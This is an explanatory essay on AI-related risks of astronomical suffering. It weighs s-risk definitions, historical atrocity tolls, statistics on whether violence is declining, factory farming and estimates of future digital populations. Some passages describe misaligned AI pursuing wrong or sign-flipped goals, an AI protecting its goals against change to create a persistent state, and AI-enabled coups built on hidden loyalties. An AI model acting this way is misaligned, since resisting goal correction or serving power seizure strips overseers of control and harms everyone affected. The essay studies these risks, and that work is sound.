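# Astronomical suffering from AI and the record of human cruelty: how the arguments about scale work

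## What is a risk of astronomical suffering?

A risk of astronomical suffering, usually shortened to suffering risk or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The idea took shape in the 2010s among people who study the long-term future, mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence and space settlement. Some of them argue that a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals could cause more misery than every war, genocide and slave system in history combined, and that this would be at least as bad as human extinction. Critics doubt the scenarios, the moral comparison, or both.

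### Background

The debate grew out of earlier work on extinction. In *Existential Risks*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the standard definition of an existential risk, which is any risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By the second half of that definition, humanity could survive and still go through an existential catastrophe, for instance a collapse from which it never recovers. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the scholarship, includes such collapses in the category, along with "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". Most of the attention, though, has gone to extinction.

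A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Writers on these risks care about it because it might control more resources than any human institution ever has, and because people might be unable to stop it.

Goal specification means giving an AI, through code or training, the aim its makers want it to pursue. If this fails, the AI is misaligned, meaning that its actual aims differ from those its makers intended. This can happen without any malfunction. Suppose a call centre pays a bonus for short calls, hoping for quick answers, and some staff earn it by hanging up on customers with difficult problems. In Bostrom's larger-scale example of the same problem, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

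That story ends in death and an empty solar system. In an s-risk, minds survive or come into existence, and they suffer. One worry is the near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but differ in a way that makes the result worse than an unrelated goal would. Another is the sign flip, an error that makes a system minimise what its makers wanted it to maximise.

### Two definitions

Writers in this field define an s-risk in two ways, and an outcome can meet one definition but not the other. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) require the suffering to be severe and astronomical in scale, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

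David Althaus and Lukas Gloor used a different standard in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). The suffering has to be "cosmically significant", by which they mean significant relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions can affect.

The historical and relative definitions can give different answers, as some invented numbers show. Let one unit be all the suffering on Earth so far, and suppose the best forecast for the future is a million units. An accident that adds a thousand units would cause a thousand times the suffering of all history, so it is an s-risk by the historical definition. But it would add only 0.1% to the expected suffering, so it hardly counts by the relative definition. Now suppose the forecast is a hundredth of a unit. A disaster that adds a tenth of a unit would multiply the expected suffering by eleven,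 but still cause far less suffering than history has. Read literally, the relative definition includes this disaster, though the word "cosmically" suggests that Althaus and Gloor did not have anything so small in mind.

The relative definition is useful for setting priorities because it identifies events that would noticeably change the total amount of suffering. But an event can gain or lose the label when somebody revises a forecast that nobody can check. The historical definition uses a fixed standard, which a comparison with the record of human cruelty needs. Both definitions are in use, sometimes in the same text. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), the text of a talk by Max Daniel, opens with the relative definition and then bases its argument on the historical one.

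Daniel introduces s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, which is nearly right. A painless extinction, for example, would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk. However, Althaus and Gloor describe an s-risk that they say is not an existential risk. They imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones, which leaves humanity's potential almost wholly intact. Daniel gives a harder case, a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Whether humanity would have fulfilled or ruined its potential there depends on how far one thinks happiness can make up for suffering.

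### Bostrom's grid and its empty column

In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is an endurable personal risk, and a fatal crash is a terminal one. For a country or a people, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. At the global level, he classed the thinning of the ozone layer as endurable and existential risk as terminal.

Bostrom later enlarged the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He added rows for harms that affect many generations or all of them, added a column for harms as slight as the loss of one hair, and renamed the "terminal" column "crushing". At the outer edges he added two labels in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity. He explained in a note that, on some theories of value, a state of being can be much worse than death or nonexistence, but he did not discuss this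 further and put no risk in the hellish column.

Sotala and Gloor went back to a smaller grid and filled it in:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Extended torture, then death |

Sotala and Gloor begin their case for the last column with individuals. They cite a survey in which most of the severely ill hospital patients who responded rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Several countries allow voluntary euthanasia, and some people choose it. Sotala and Gloor concede that the survey answers are judgements made in advance, which may not match what people feel once they are in that condition.

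All of this evidence concerns the personal row, and applying it to the global row relies on an analogy. The analogy is incomplete because patients judge their own lives, but nobody lives the life of a civilisation. To judge a civilisation, someone has to add up many lives, and moral theories differ on how to do that, or whether to do it at all.

Critics have attacked the grid on other grounds. In *Calamity Theory*, a book on existential risk, the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* includes the complaint that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk needlessly high, excluding mass suffering that humanity survives. This is a fair reading of the 2002 text. Bostrom calls a conventional world war or a decade-long Nazi-style Reich extremely horrible, but he classifies both as endurable global risks because humanity could eventually recover. The hellish column does little to answer the complaint, because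 it covers a possible future catastrophe without changing how past atrocities are classified.

Émile Torres raises a more technical objection in *A New Typology of Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, pointing out that "personal", "local" and "global" describe extent in space, while a row for generations describes extent in time. This matters for suffering because a short agony across a galaxy and a very long one in a single city could add up to the same total and still fall in different rows.

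### Three types of outcome

Sotala and Gloor treat time separately when they classify outcomes. They use a deliberately crude score: +1 for a predominantly happy life, −1 for a predominantly unhappy one, and 0 for never existing. A net suffering outcome is one in which the unhappy outnumber the happy at some moment. The total is then negative, so an empty world would be better by this measure. A pan-generational net suffering outcome is one in which the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live.

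An outcome can involve astronomical suffering even if only a minority of the population suffers hellishly. The population would be so large that this minority's suffering alone would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

The populations below are invented. We assume that every miserable life is hellish and that 100 billion such lives would contain as much suffering as all of history. Here, "bn" means billion and "tn" means trillion.

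| Imagined future | Happy, worst moment | Miserable, worst moment | Happy, all future time | Miserable, all future time | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast, rich civilisation that neglects one group | 1,000,000 tn | 1,000 tn | 10,000,000 tn | 10,000 tn | Astronomical |
| Earth has one terrible century | 2 bn | 6 bn | 500 bn | 20 bn | Net |
| Vast dark age, then recovery | 1,000 tn | 9,000 tn | 900,000 tn | 20,000 tn | Astronomical and net |
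| Earth never recovers | 2 bn | 6 bn | 20 bn | 60 bn | Net and pan-generational net |
| Vast civilisation, permanently hellish | 1,000 tn | 9,000 tn | 10,000 tn | 90,000 tn | All three |

The two Earth-bound futures are dreadful, but their numbers are too small for either to be an s-risk by the historical definition. The rich civilisation is one, even though roughly 999 of every 1,000 of its inhabitants live happily. People who hear "astronomical suffering" probably picture the permanently hellish future at the bottom of the table. It is much easier to argue that s-risks are as bad as extinction for that future than for the rich civilisation. Sotala and Gloor say that a classical utilitarian (someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and adds them up) might accept the rich civilisation's suffering because it comes with so much happiness.

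The scoring also counts lives without considering how long they last. If miserable lives are much shorter than happy ones, happy lives can outnumber miserable ones at every moment even though most of the lives ever lived are miserable. The scoring ignores intensity too, so a mildly unhappy life and a tortured one both score −1. Sotala and Gloor call their calculus simplified, and it is best used to name outcomes rather than measure them.

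### Division by cause

The usual sorting by cause goes back to the researcher Tobias Baumann, and DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, adopts it.

- **Incidental** s-risks are by-products of some other goal. An AI might run detailed simulations of evolution for scientific reasons, with creatures inside them that can feel.
- **Agential** s-risks involve harm on purpose, by a vengeful or malevolent person with control over powerful technology, or by an AI that deliberately creates suffering.
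- **Natural** s-risks arise without any agent's doing. Wild animals suffer now, and something similar could persist on a larger scale if future civilisations never make its relief a priority.

DiGiovanni's historical parallel for the incidental kind is factory farming, where nobody wants the animals to suffer, and for the agential kind it is the systematic cruelty of dictators. Daniel thinks that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of what people should worry about. His examples include the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might create worker programs that learn through pain, much as a child learns about a hot plate. He also gives the example of conflict, in which one side threatens or inflicts suffering to get its way, without wanting suffering for its own sake.

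The categories can overlap. If a sign flip reversed an AI's goal, the AI might deliberately pursue suffering even though its makers wanted the opposite. The harm would be agential because the AI intended it, but also accidental because its makers did not.

### Where the idea came from

The founding text is *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), an essay by Brian Tomasik, an American researcher who had written for years about the suffering of wild animals. The essay lists several ways in which settling space could multiply suffering. Settlers might carry animal life to other planets. Powerful computers might run simulations whose inhabitants feel pain. Large AI systems might contain "suffering subroutines", component programs similar enough to the brain's pain processes that they suffer. The last item on the list is possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. Tomasik expected space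 settlement to increase suffering even if humans stayed in control, but he advised people who shared his worry to bargain with supporters of settlement instead of fighting them.

Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. He also co-founded the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), which produced much of the later work, including the pieces by Sotala, Gloor and Daniel described above. The other group devoted to the subject is the Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Baumann's work. The literature is small, and many of its contributors hold suffering-focused views, meaning they give preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness.

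At least one defender of space colonisation also accepts the concept. After Torres argued that colonisation would bring enormous suffering, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) wrote a rebuttal, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He found Torres's picture largely flawed but agreed that concern for s-risks belongs in any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space.

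### The scale argument

Daniel rejects the argument that people should prevent s-risks first because they are the worst risks. "Worst" here refers only to scope and severity, and a risk can rank highest on both while being too improbable, or too hard to influence, to be worth working on. Sotala and Gloor hold that a risk merits work only if its outcome is severe enough, its probability is reasonable, and the work could reduce either the severity or the probability.

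The argument about AI and scale therefore needs more than a frightening outcome. Its conclusion is that preventing AI-caused astronomical suffering matters about as much as preventing human extinction, provided that people can do something about it. It has four premises:

1. **Many minds.** The future could hold so many beings capable of suffering that severe suffering among even a small fraction of them would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far.
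2. **A route to suffering.** A mistake in the goals of a powerful AI could lead it to create or sustain such suffering, and would not always end in extinction alone.
3. **Badness comparable to extinction.** An outcome of this kind would be about as bad as human extinction, or worse.
4. **Sufficient probability.** The chance of such an outcome is large enough to count when people decide what to work on.

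## How much suffering has human cruelty caused, and what has limited it?

By the historical definition, an s-risk would have to involve more suffering than all the suffering on Earth so far. Human cruelty is probably a small part of that total, because disease, hunger and predators were hurting people and animals long before there were tyrants. The popular claim that a badly built AI could cause more suffering than every atrocity in history therefore sets a lower threshold than the definition does. Historians have figures for atrocities but none for the other suffering, and nobody has measured the total.

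### The worst cases

The Holocaust is among the best documented. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered six million Jews, a figure that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum bases on German documents and on population data from before and after the war. About 2.7 million of the victims died at five killing centres, some 925,000 of them at Treblinka. The regime also killed around three million Soviet prisoners of war and around seven million Soviet civilians, according to *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*. (The civilians include 1.3 million Jews whom the six million already covers.)

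The research database SlaveVoyages estimates that Atlantic slave traders forced 12.5 million people onto ships in Africa over more than three centuries and landed 10.7 million of them. It holds records of 36,000 of the roughly 41,000 voyages that probably took place.

Death tolls for earlier events are much less reliable. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists estimates from 8 to 36 million dead for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China. Historians long inferred the loss from a drop in the tax census, but a rebellion also removes census-takers, so some of the missing people may just have gone uncounted. Popular lists credit the Mongol conquests with about 40 million dead, but historians use that name for many separate wars over two centuries, so Cirillo and Taleb regard the total as artificial. They consider dividing long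 events into 25-year periods, but question why the length should be 25 years rather than 17.

Death tolls are uncertain even for the nineteenth century. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found published totals between 10 and 70 million for the Taiping rebellion in China. The Correlates of War project, which keeps the standard dataset on modern wars, lists about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's second phase and has no figure for its first. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, says that the European settlement of the Americas killed perhaps 20 million people, not counting deaths from unintended epidemics.

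| Case | Estimate | What the number counts | Cruelty or neglect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 48–85 million | Deaths of soldiers and civilians | Both |
| Taiping rebellion | 10–70 million | Deaths, including famine and disease | Both, in unknown shares |
| An Lushan rebellion | 8–36 million | Deaths, partly inferred from tax records | Unknown |
| European settlement of the Americas | About 20 million | Deaths, without unintended epidemics | Mostly cruelty |
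| Atlantic slave trade | 12.5 million | People forced onto ships | Cruelty for profit |
| Holocaust | 6 million | Jews murdered (also part of the war's toll) | Cruelty |

Some of the largest death tolls come from policies that were not meant to kill. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed between 15 and 45 million people by most estimates. Officials seized grain based on invented harvest figures, and they neglected the starving and used force to keep taking more. In the Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, agents took hostages and shot people to enforce rubber quotas, and hunger and disease then killed many more. The often repeated figure of ten million dead is little better than a guess because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

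### Why a death toll measures suffering badly

A death toll records how many people died, but not how badly or how long they suffered before they died. To measure that suffering, one would multiply its intensity by its duration for each victim and add up the results.

How long suffering lasts can greatly change an estimate of its total. The voyage across the Atlantic killed most of the 1.8 million captives who never landed, and a list of death tolls would record those deaths. It would omit the years that the 10.7 million who landed spent in slavery. If they survived for ten years on average (an assumed figure), that makes 107 million person-years of slavery, not counting anyone born into it. A death toll also includes soldiers killed instantly by shells, whose deaths add almost nothing to the total suffering.

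Intensity is harder to measure because it has no unit. Suppose a famine leaves a million people hungry for a year, while a regime tortures a thousand people for a month. If torture is 100 times as bad as hunger, the torture equals about 8,000 person-years of hunger, compared with the famine's million. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the torture equals about 830,000, which is close to the famine's total. No survey or brain scan settles which multiplier is right. Someone who thinks the worst pain is incomparably worse than milder pain will rank the disasters of history very differently from someone who doesn't.

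The death tolls also leave out the wounded, the raped, the bereaved and everyone who lived in fear. This omission matters more than usual here because the victims in an s-risk stay alive.

### Is violence declining?

If cruelty were declining on its own, its history would be a poor guide to the future. The best-known case for a decline is Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen over the centuries. He counts deaths as a share of the world's population at the time. On that measure, at least nine atrocities before the twentieth century may have been worse than the Second World War, and the First World War is not among the ten worst.

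Pinker defends using rates because they measure how likely someone born at random into an era is to become a victim. He argues that preferring raw totals leads to absurd results, since halving the population while keeping the murder rate the same would count as a bigger improvement than cutting murder by a third. Cirillo and Taleb respond with a jibe from the psychologist Robert Epstein, that in a world of nine billion people Pinker might be satisfied with "a mere two million" war deaths a year.

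Pinker is right that a person born today is less likely to suffer violence than one born in an earlier century. But s-risks are defined by comparing total amounts of suffering, and a total can grow while the rate falls. If violence per person became a thousand times rarer and the population grew a millionfold, there would be a thousand times as many victims. So even if the decline is real, it doesn't weaken the first premise of the scale argument, which concerns how many minds there could be.

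Whether the decline is real, at least for war, depends on the statistics of rare events. War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large wars account for most of the total. Clauset (2019) illustrates this with height in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. If Americans kept their average height but the heights followed a heavy-tailed curve, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could meet thousands of these people, see only tiny ones, and wrongly conclude that no giants were left. In the same way, a long period without a very large war may not mean that such wars have become less likely.

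Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 dead, and fitted a curve to the largest. The fit implied an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than exist. So they stretched the scale with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H · log((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where Y is a conflict's death toll rescaled to today's population, L is a minimum size and H is the world population. The formula leaves an ordinary war almost unchanged but moves H out to infinity. They fitted the curve on the stretched scale and converted the result back. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people in today's world, the average came out at about 37 million deaths, twice what a simple average of the record gives.

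They also found that, in raw numbers, conflicts that killed at least five million people began about 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied by even more than that. Seventy years without such a conflict is therefore very little evidence either way.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the idea of a "long peace" since 1945 more directly. He used the 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003 and called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. A large war began every 2.7 years on average from 1914 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To estimate how often such a lull would occur by chance, Clauset kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, and repeated this many times.

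About 62% of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one after 1945, even though the simulation included no trend toward peace. About 11% contained a run of large wars as bad as 1914–1939. Clauset estimates that the pattern after 1945 would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003 to be good evidence of change. His model also gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. He accepts that something may have changed, but argues that any change was too modest to detect yet.

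Other statisticians have found a break in the series using methods designed to search for one. Fagan and colleagues detected changes around 1910 and 1950, and less firmly in the 1830s and in 1994. The changes appeared in both raw deaths and deaths per head. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) identified 1950 as the most likely turning point. Nygård told Science Norway that wars since the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as earlier ones, though his statistician colleagues were less sure of the date. In other studies, the result depends on the measure used. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* notes that Spagat and van Weezel found a drop from 1950 only when they divided deaths by world population, and *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no evidence of a decline in raw war sizes.

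A modest improvement after 1950 seems more likely than not, but it is not secure. In 2020 the University of York's *Study settles the score on whether the modern world is less violent* described the previous 30 years as more peaceful. But according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, and there were 65 conflicts involving states, the most in any year since its records began in 1946. Deaths from attacks on civilians reached their highest level since 1994, mainly because of the massacres around El Fasher in Sudan. Even so, organised violence killed about 3 people in every 100,000 in 2025, while the Second World War killed roughly 500 in every 100,000 each year. The comparison is rough because the wartime figure includes deaths from hunger and disease, but that difference doesn't come close to explaining the gap.

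In *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to Taleb, Pinker allows that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become worse. He adds that four of the six declines in his book concern other things, such as slavery, judicial torture and violent crime, which don't follow the statistics of war. Nobody expects slave auctions, for example, to return suddenly at ten times their old size. The point about these other declines is his strongest here, because a lasting institution that keeps people in misery resembles an s-risk more than a battle does.

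### What a heavy tail means for "the worst so far"

The deadliest war on record is a poor guide to how deadly a future war could be. Records are a better guide for a thin-tailed quantity such as human height, where the next record-holder will beat the last by a centimetre or two. In Clauset's fit, a war ten times as deadly as another is only about 3.4 times as rare. On the same curve, a war that broke the Second World War's record of 16.6 million battle deaths would have an even chance of passing 60 million. That number deserves little trust because it extrapolates beyond all the data, but the general point does not depend on it.

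*Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* compares the sizes of individual attacks and battles within conflicts since 1989. It concludes that any modern conflict could produce a very large event, even after years of small ones.

The number of people alive limits how many a war can kill, though. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the people then alive. The heavy tail makes it reasonable to expect that a war will one day be deadlier than any so far, but a war in a world of eight billion people cannot have an astronomical number of victims.

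### Factory farming

Most of the cases so far involve people who meant to do harm, or who accepted it while fighting for something else. In factory farming, the suffering comes from indifference. Farmers and shoppers want cheap meat and would be just as content if the animals felt nothing.

According to DiGiovanni, farmers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. The yearly number has since passed 80 billion, most of them chickens, and farmed fish add roughly a hundred billion more. If the number of land animals rose in a straight line from 1970 to 2020, farmers killed about two trillion over those fifty years, compared with the roughly 117 billion humans who have ever been born.

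People disagree about how much suffering that represents, including whether to count deaths or time lived. A chicken bred for meat lives for about six weeks, so if every animal lived that long, 80 billion deaths a year would mean only about 9 billion animals alive at once. The real number is higher because hens, pigs and cattle live longer. People also disagree about whether fish and shrimp feel anything, and whether a cow on pasture has a bad life.

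The biggest disagreement is over how much an animal's pain counts compared with a human's. Two trillion animals living six weeks each adds up to about 230 billion years of life. If chickens feel nothing, the total suffering is zero. If their whole lives are distressing and their distress counts a thousandth as much as a human's, the total is equivalent to 230 million human years of misery. If it counts equally, factory farming has caused far more suffering than all human atrocities combined.

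DiGiovanni suggests that factory farming has plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. That seems doubtful if wild animals count. Fish, birds and insects have lived in enormous numbers for hundreds of millions of years, and most of their young die soon after hatching, so the claim holds only if those deaths count for very little or life in a cage counts for a great deal. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, if farm animals count for even a little, the largest source of suffering humans have built came about without malice.

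*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, an opinion post, urges campaigners to talk about suffering instead of extinction. It models AI risk on factory farming, a system that pursues efficiency without empathy for those it hurts. The comparison holds for the motive but is weaker for the means, because a farm can't produce meat without animals, while a machine pursuing its own goal might not need anything that can feel.

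### What has limited deliberate cruelty

The same post claims that AI would remove the limits on cruelty, which it lists as empathy, fatigue, laziness and mortality. This is too hasty, because some of those limits were never very effective and the list omits the most important one.

Death is the firmest limit on how much cruelty can make a person suffer, and starvation or exhaustion usually ends the most extreme suffering within months. An AI with excellent medicine could keep prisoners alive longer than any jailer in history, but a human body still wears out in about a century. The limit would disappear only for digital minds.

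Pity and fatigue have been much weaker limits. In July 1942, at Józefów in Poland, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse any man who did not feel up to shooting Jewish women, children and old people. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen out of nearly 500 stepped forward at first. More dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed some 1,500 people. SS leaders worried about the strain on the shooters, which was one reason they turned to gas. Automation would remove whatever restraint pity and fatigue still provide, but the Nazi regime had already overcome much of it with 1940s technology, murdering 2.7 million people at the killing centres.

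Pity does limit suffering over longer periods. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2018), Kaj Sotala argued that people will cause serious suffering when it is the easiest way to get what they want. But he said many still try to avoid needless suffering, as the campaigns against factory farming show. He worried that an AI without anything like empathy would have no motive to spare its workers if it found that they were more productive when they suffered.

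The post's list of limits on cruelty leaves out the need for other people's help. Hitler needed people to guard camps, drive trains and type deportation lists. Every large atrocity has needed thousands of helpers, and any of them might desert, warn the victims, leak documents or join a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought, argues that anyone seizing power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the same work could make that cooperation unnecessary. It warns about systems built to obey one leader, systems with deliberately hidden loyalties, and a small group keeping the most capable AI for itself. The paper is about seizing power and doesn't claim that whoever seized it would go on to torture anyone, though a ruler who no longer needs helpers also has less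 reason to fear them.

Regimes also end. Hitler's lasted twelve years, and within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953 his successors began releasing more than a million prisoners from the camps. DiGiovanni worries that AI could create a persistent state, a condition that the world would not leave for a very long time. An AI judges every plan by its present goals, including any plan to change those goals, so it would tend to protect them. Its copies would also share its goals, whereas a dictator's heirs may not share his views. This argument is about how a capable AI with fixed goals would reason. Nobody has observed a government run by one, and human institutions meant to last forever have a poor record of doing so.

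Distance once protected people too. Cirillo and Taleb remark that a war among the Romans could not have affected anyone in Australia, whereas a war in the Middle East could now draw in the whole world. Even in the twentieth century, refugees could cross a border, and other states could fight back. This protection would fail completely only if one power controlled everything, a situation that Sotala, following Bostrom, calls a singleton. Sotala could think of few ways to reach a singleton other than superintelligence. Mass surveillance by cameras and software would weaken the protection inside one country long before that, but it would not stop neighbouring countries from intervening.

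Pinker notes that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for most deaths from war and genocide in the twentieth century. He writes that one could argue the world has just come through a run of "stupendous bad luck". David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), cited by DiGiovanni, take much the same history as a warning. They call people "malevolent" if they score high on psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, and argue that such people are unusually drawn to power and often good at winning it. They propose research on hard-to-fake tests for these traits, so that institutions could keep such people out of positions of great power, including control of advanced AI.

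Both readings attribute a lot to individuals. Psychologists cannot examine dead dictators, and all three men came to power through parties and in crises that might have produced somebody similar. But the concern does not require a misaligned AI. A system that does exactly what its owner wants would suit a cruel owner perfectly, so making AI obedient would not reduce this danger and could increase it.

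Institutions, however, have limited cruelty. Pinker cites figures from the political scientist Rudolph Rummel showing that democracies murder far fewer people than other governments do. For most of history, slavery was legal and ordinary across much of the world, and today no government defends it. Courts, elections and a free press made it harder for cruel people to act, so neither change relied on such people becoming rare. These institutions can survive the arrival of AI if people protect them. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that no single leader have unchecked control over those systems. Police machines that reliably refused to commit atrocities would limit cruelty better than the police battalion at Józefów did.

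Institutions protect those who can vote, sue or at least find someone to speak for them. Factory farming grew to its present size mostly after 1970, and much of that growth took place in democracies. Pinker finds that people became less violent towards one another over the same decades.

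## How could future suffering exceed everything in history?

To estimate the suffering in a possible future, one multiplies four numbers: how many minds it contains, what share of them suffer severely, how intense the suffering is, and how long it lasts. The total is called "astronomical" almost entirely because of the number of minds. Sotala and Gloor write that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Both figures come from earlier papers that are not about suffering.

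### Where the population figures come from

The 10^25 figure comes from assumptions in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper on how many good lives humanity loses by settling space late. Bostrom assumes that machinery around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^25 simulated people, though he doesn't state that number himself. He then multiplies by the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and concludes that humanity loses about 10^38 lives for each century of delay.

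Bostrom takes the figure of 10^42 operations per second from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about planet-sized computers, which would require a kind of nanotechnology that nobody has. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so Bradbury's machine would have to perform about 2.6 × 10^15 operations per joule. Today's AI chips perform about a trillion simple operations per joule, so hardware would have to become a few thousand times more efficient, which physics seems to allow. Even with today's chips, the same star would support roughly 4 × 10^21 minds, so the estimate depends much more on capturing a star's whole output than on better chips.

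The estimate of how much computing a brain requires could be too high or too low. Some forecasters use 10^15 operations per second, which would raise the population to 10^27. If a mind depends on the detailed chemistry inside each neuron, each mind would need far more computing, and the population would be far smaller.

Sotala and Gloor's figure for the number of reachable galaxies comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), *Eternity in six hours*, but it is too low. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes could reach 116 million galaxies at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.13 billion at 99%. Their paper also contains numbers in the tens of millions, but those count the galaxies from which aliens could already have reached Earth.

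Armstrong and Sandberg consider technology that does not exist but that known physics allows. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce any natural process and automate any task that people can perform. On those assumptions, machines put a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, mine the planet, and throw the material into orbit as more solar collectors, which supply power for faster mining. Because the growth is exponential, the machines dismantle the whole planet in about 31 years. The collectors then power the launch of probes to every reachable galaxy, each carrying a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. In their slowest case, the launch uses as much energy as the Sun puts out in six hours.

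Armstrong and Sandberg admit that it is much easier to show that a machine is compatible with physics than to work out when or how anyone could build it. Another reason for caution is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, which they wrote the paper to sharpen. If settling the universe is this easy, civilisations in millions of other galaxies have had time to reach us, yet none seems to have done so. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, which would not affect the calculation, but it may also be that civilisations usually destroy themselves before they can spread, in which case these enormous populations will probably never exist.

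### A trillion sufferers around one star

The number of sufferers around a single star could exceed the number of humans ever born. Suppose that 10^25 minds live around the star and that one in ten trillion suffers severely. That makes a trillion (10^12) sufferers. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion humans have ever been born, so the sufferers would outnumber them by more than eight to one. The estimate was last updated in November 2022, and births since then have added only about half a billion.

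The 117 billion figure is rough. The Bureau starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and applies assumed birth rates to assumed populations, with an average life of about ten years for most of the human past. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method and questions that short lifespan. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* says the total seems far too small. Halving the estimate would raise the ratio from eight to about seventeen, and doubling it would lower the ratio to about four, but either change hardly matters here.

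The share who suffer matters much more, but there is no evidence for one in ten trillion, however cautious it sounds, or for any other figure. Digital minds would probably be copies of a limited number of designs, running under common rules, so one flaw or one safeguard would affect enormous numbers of them at once. We therefore can't assume that something must go badly wrong for at least one of 10^25 minds, as we could if each were a separate accident, like those that happen every day in a large city. The true share could easily be zero or a large part of the population, and a tiny share in between may be the least likely result.

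A head count also doesn't measure how long people suffered. Most of the 117 billion did not spend their whole lives in agony, and many died as infants. Dividing the Bureau's births in each period by its birth rates gives a total of about two trillion years of human life. Even if every one of those years had been severe suffering, which is clearly false, our trillion sufferers would exceed the total in just over two years. If a tenth of those years had been, it would take about ten weeks.

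A total measured in years of severe suffering counts each year as equally intense for everyone. Sotala and Gloor raise the possibility that future technology could create states of mind worse than any a biological brain can produce. If it did, the total would be higher by a factor nobody can estimate.

### Which history?

Claims about AI and the worst suffering in history use several baselines, and the result depends enormously on which one a writer uses. A baseline for human cruelty might assume a billion victims who each suffered severely for ten years. A baseline for all human suffering might count a tenth of the two trillion years.

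Animal suffering is harder to estimate. Nobody has counted the animals, but ecologists use round numbers such as 10^15 fish alive at any time and perhaps a thousand times as many insects. We can suppose that both have existed in those numbers for 400 million years, and that a year in the life of a fish or an insect contains a millionth as much suffering as a year of severe human suffering. That weight is a pure guess, as are the number of victims and the figure of one tenth.

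| Baseline | Assumed total, in years of severe human suffering | When a trillion sufferers would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of human cruelty | 10^10 | After 4 days |
| All human suffering | 2 × 10^11 | After 10 weeks |
| All fish so far | 4 × 10^17 | After 400,000 years |
| All fish and insects so far | 4 × 10^20 | After 400 million years |

The popular claim uses the first row. The historical definition of an s-risk uses something like the last row, unless insects feel nothing. That standard is so demanding that a trillion people would have to be in torment for a very long time to meet it.

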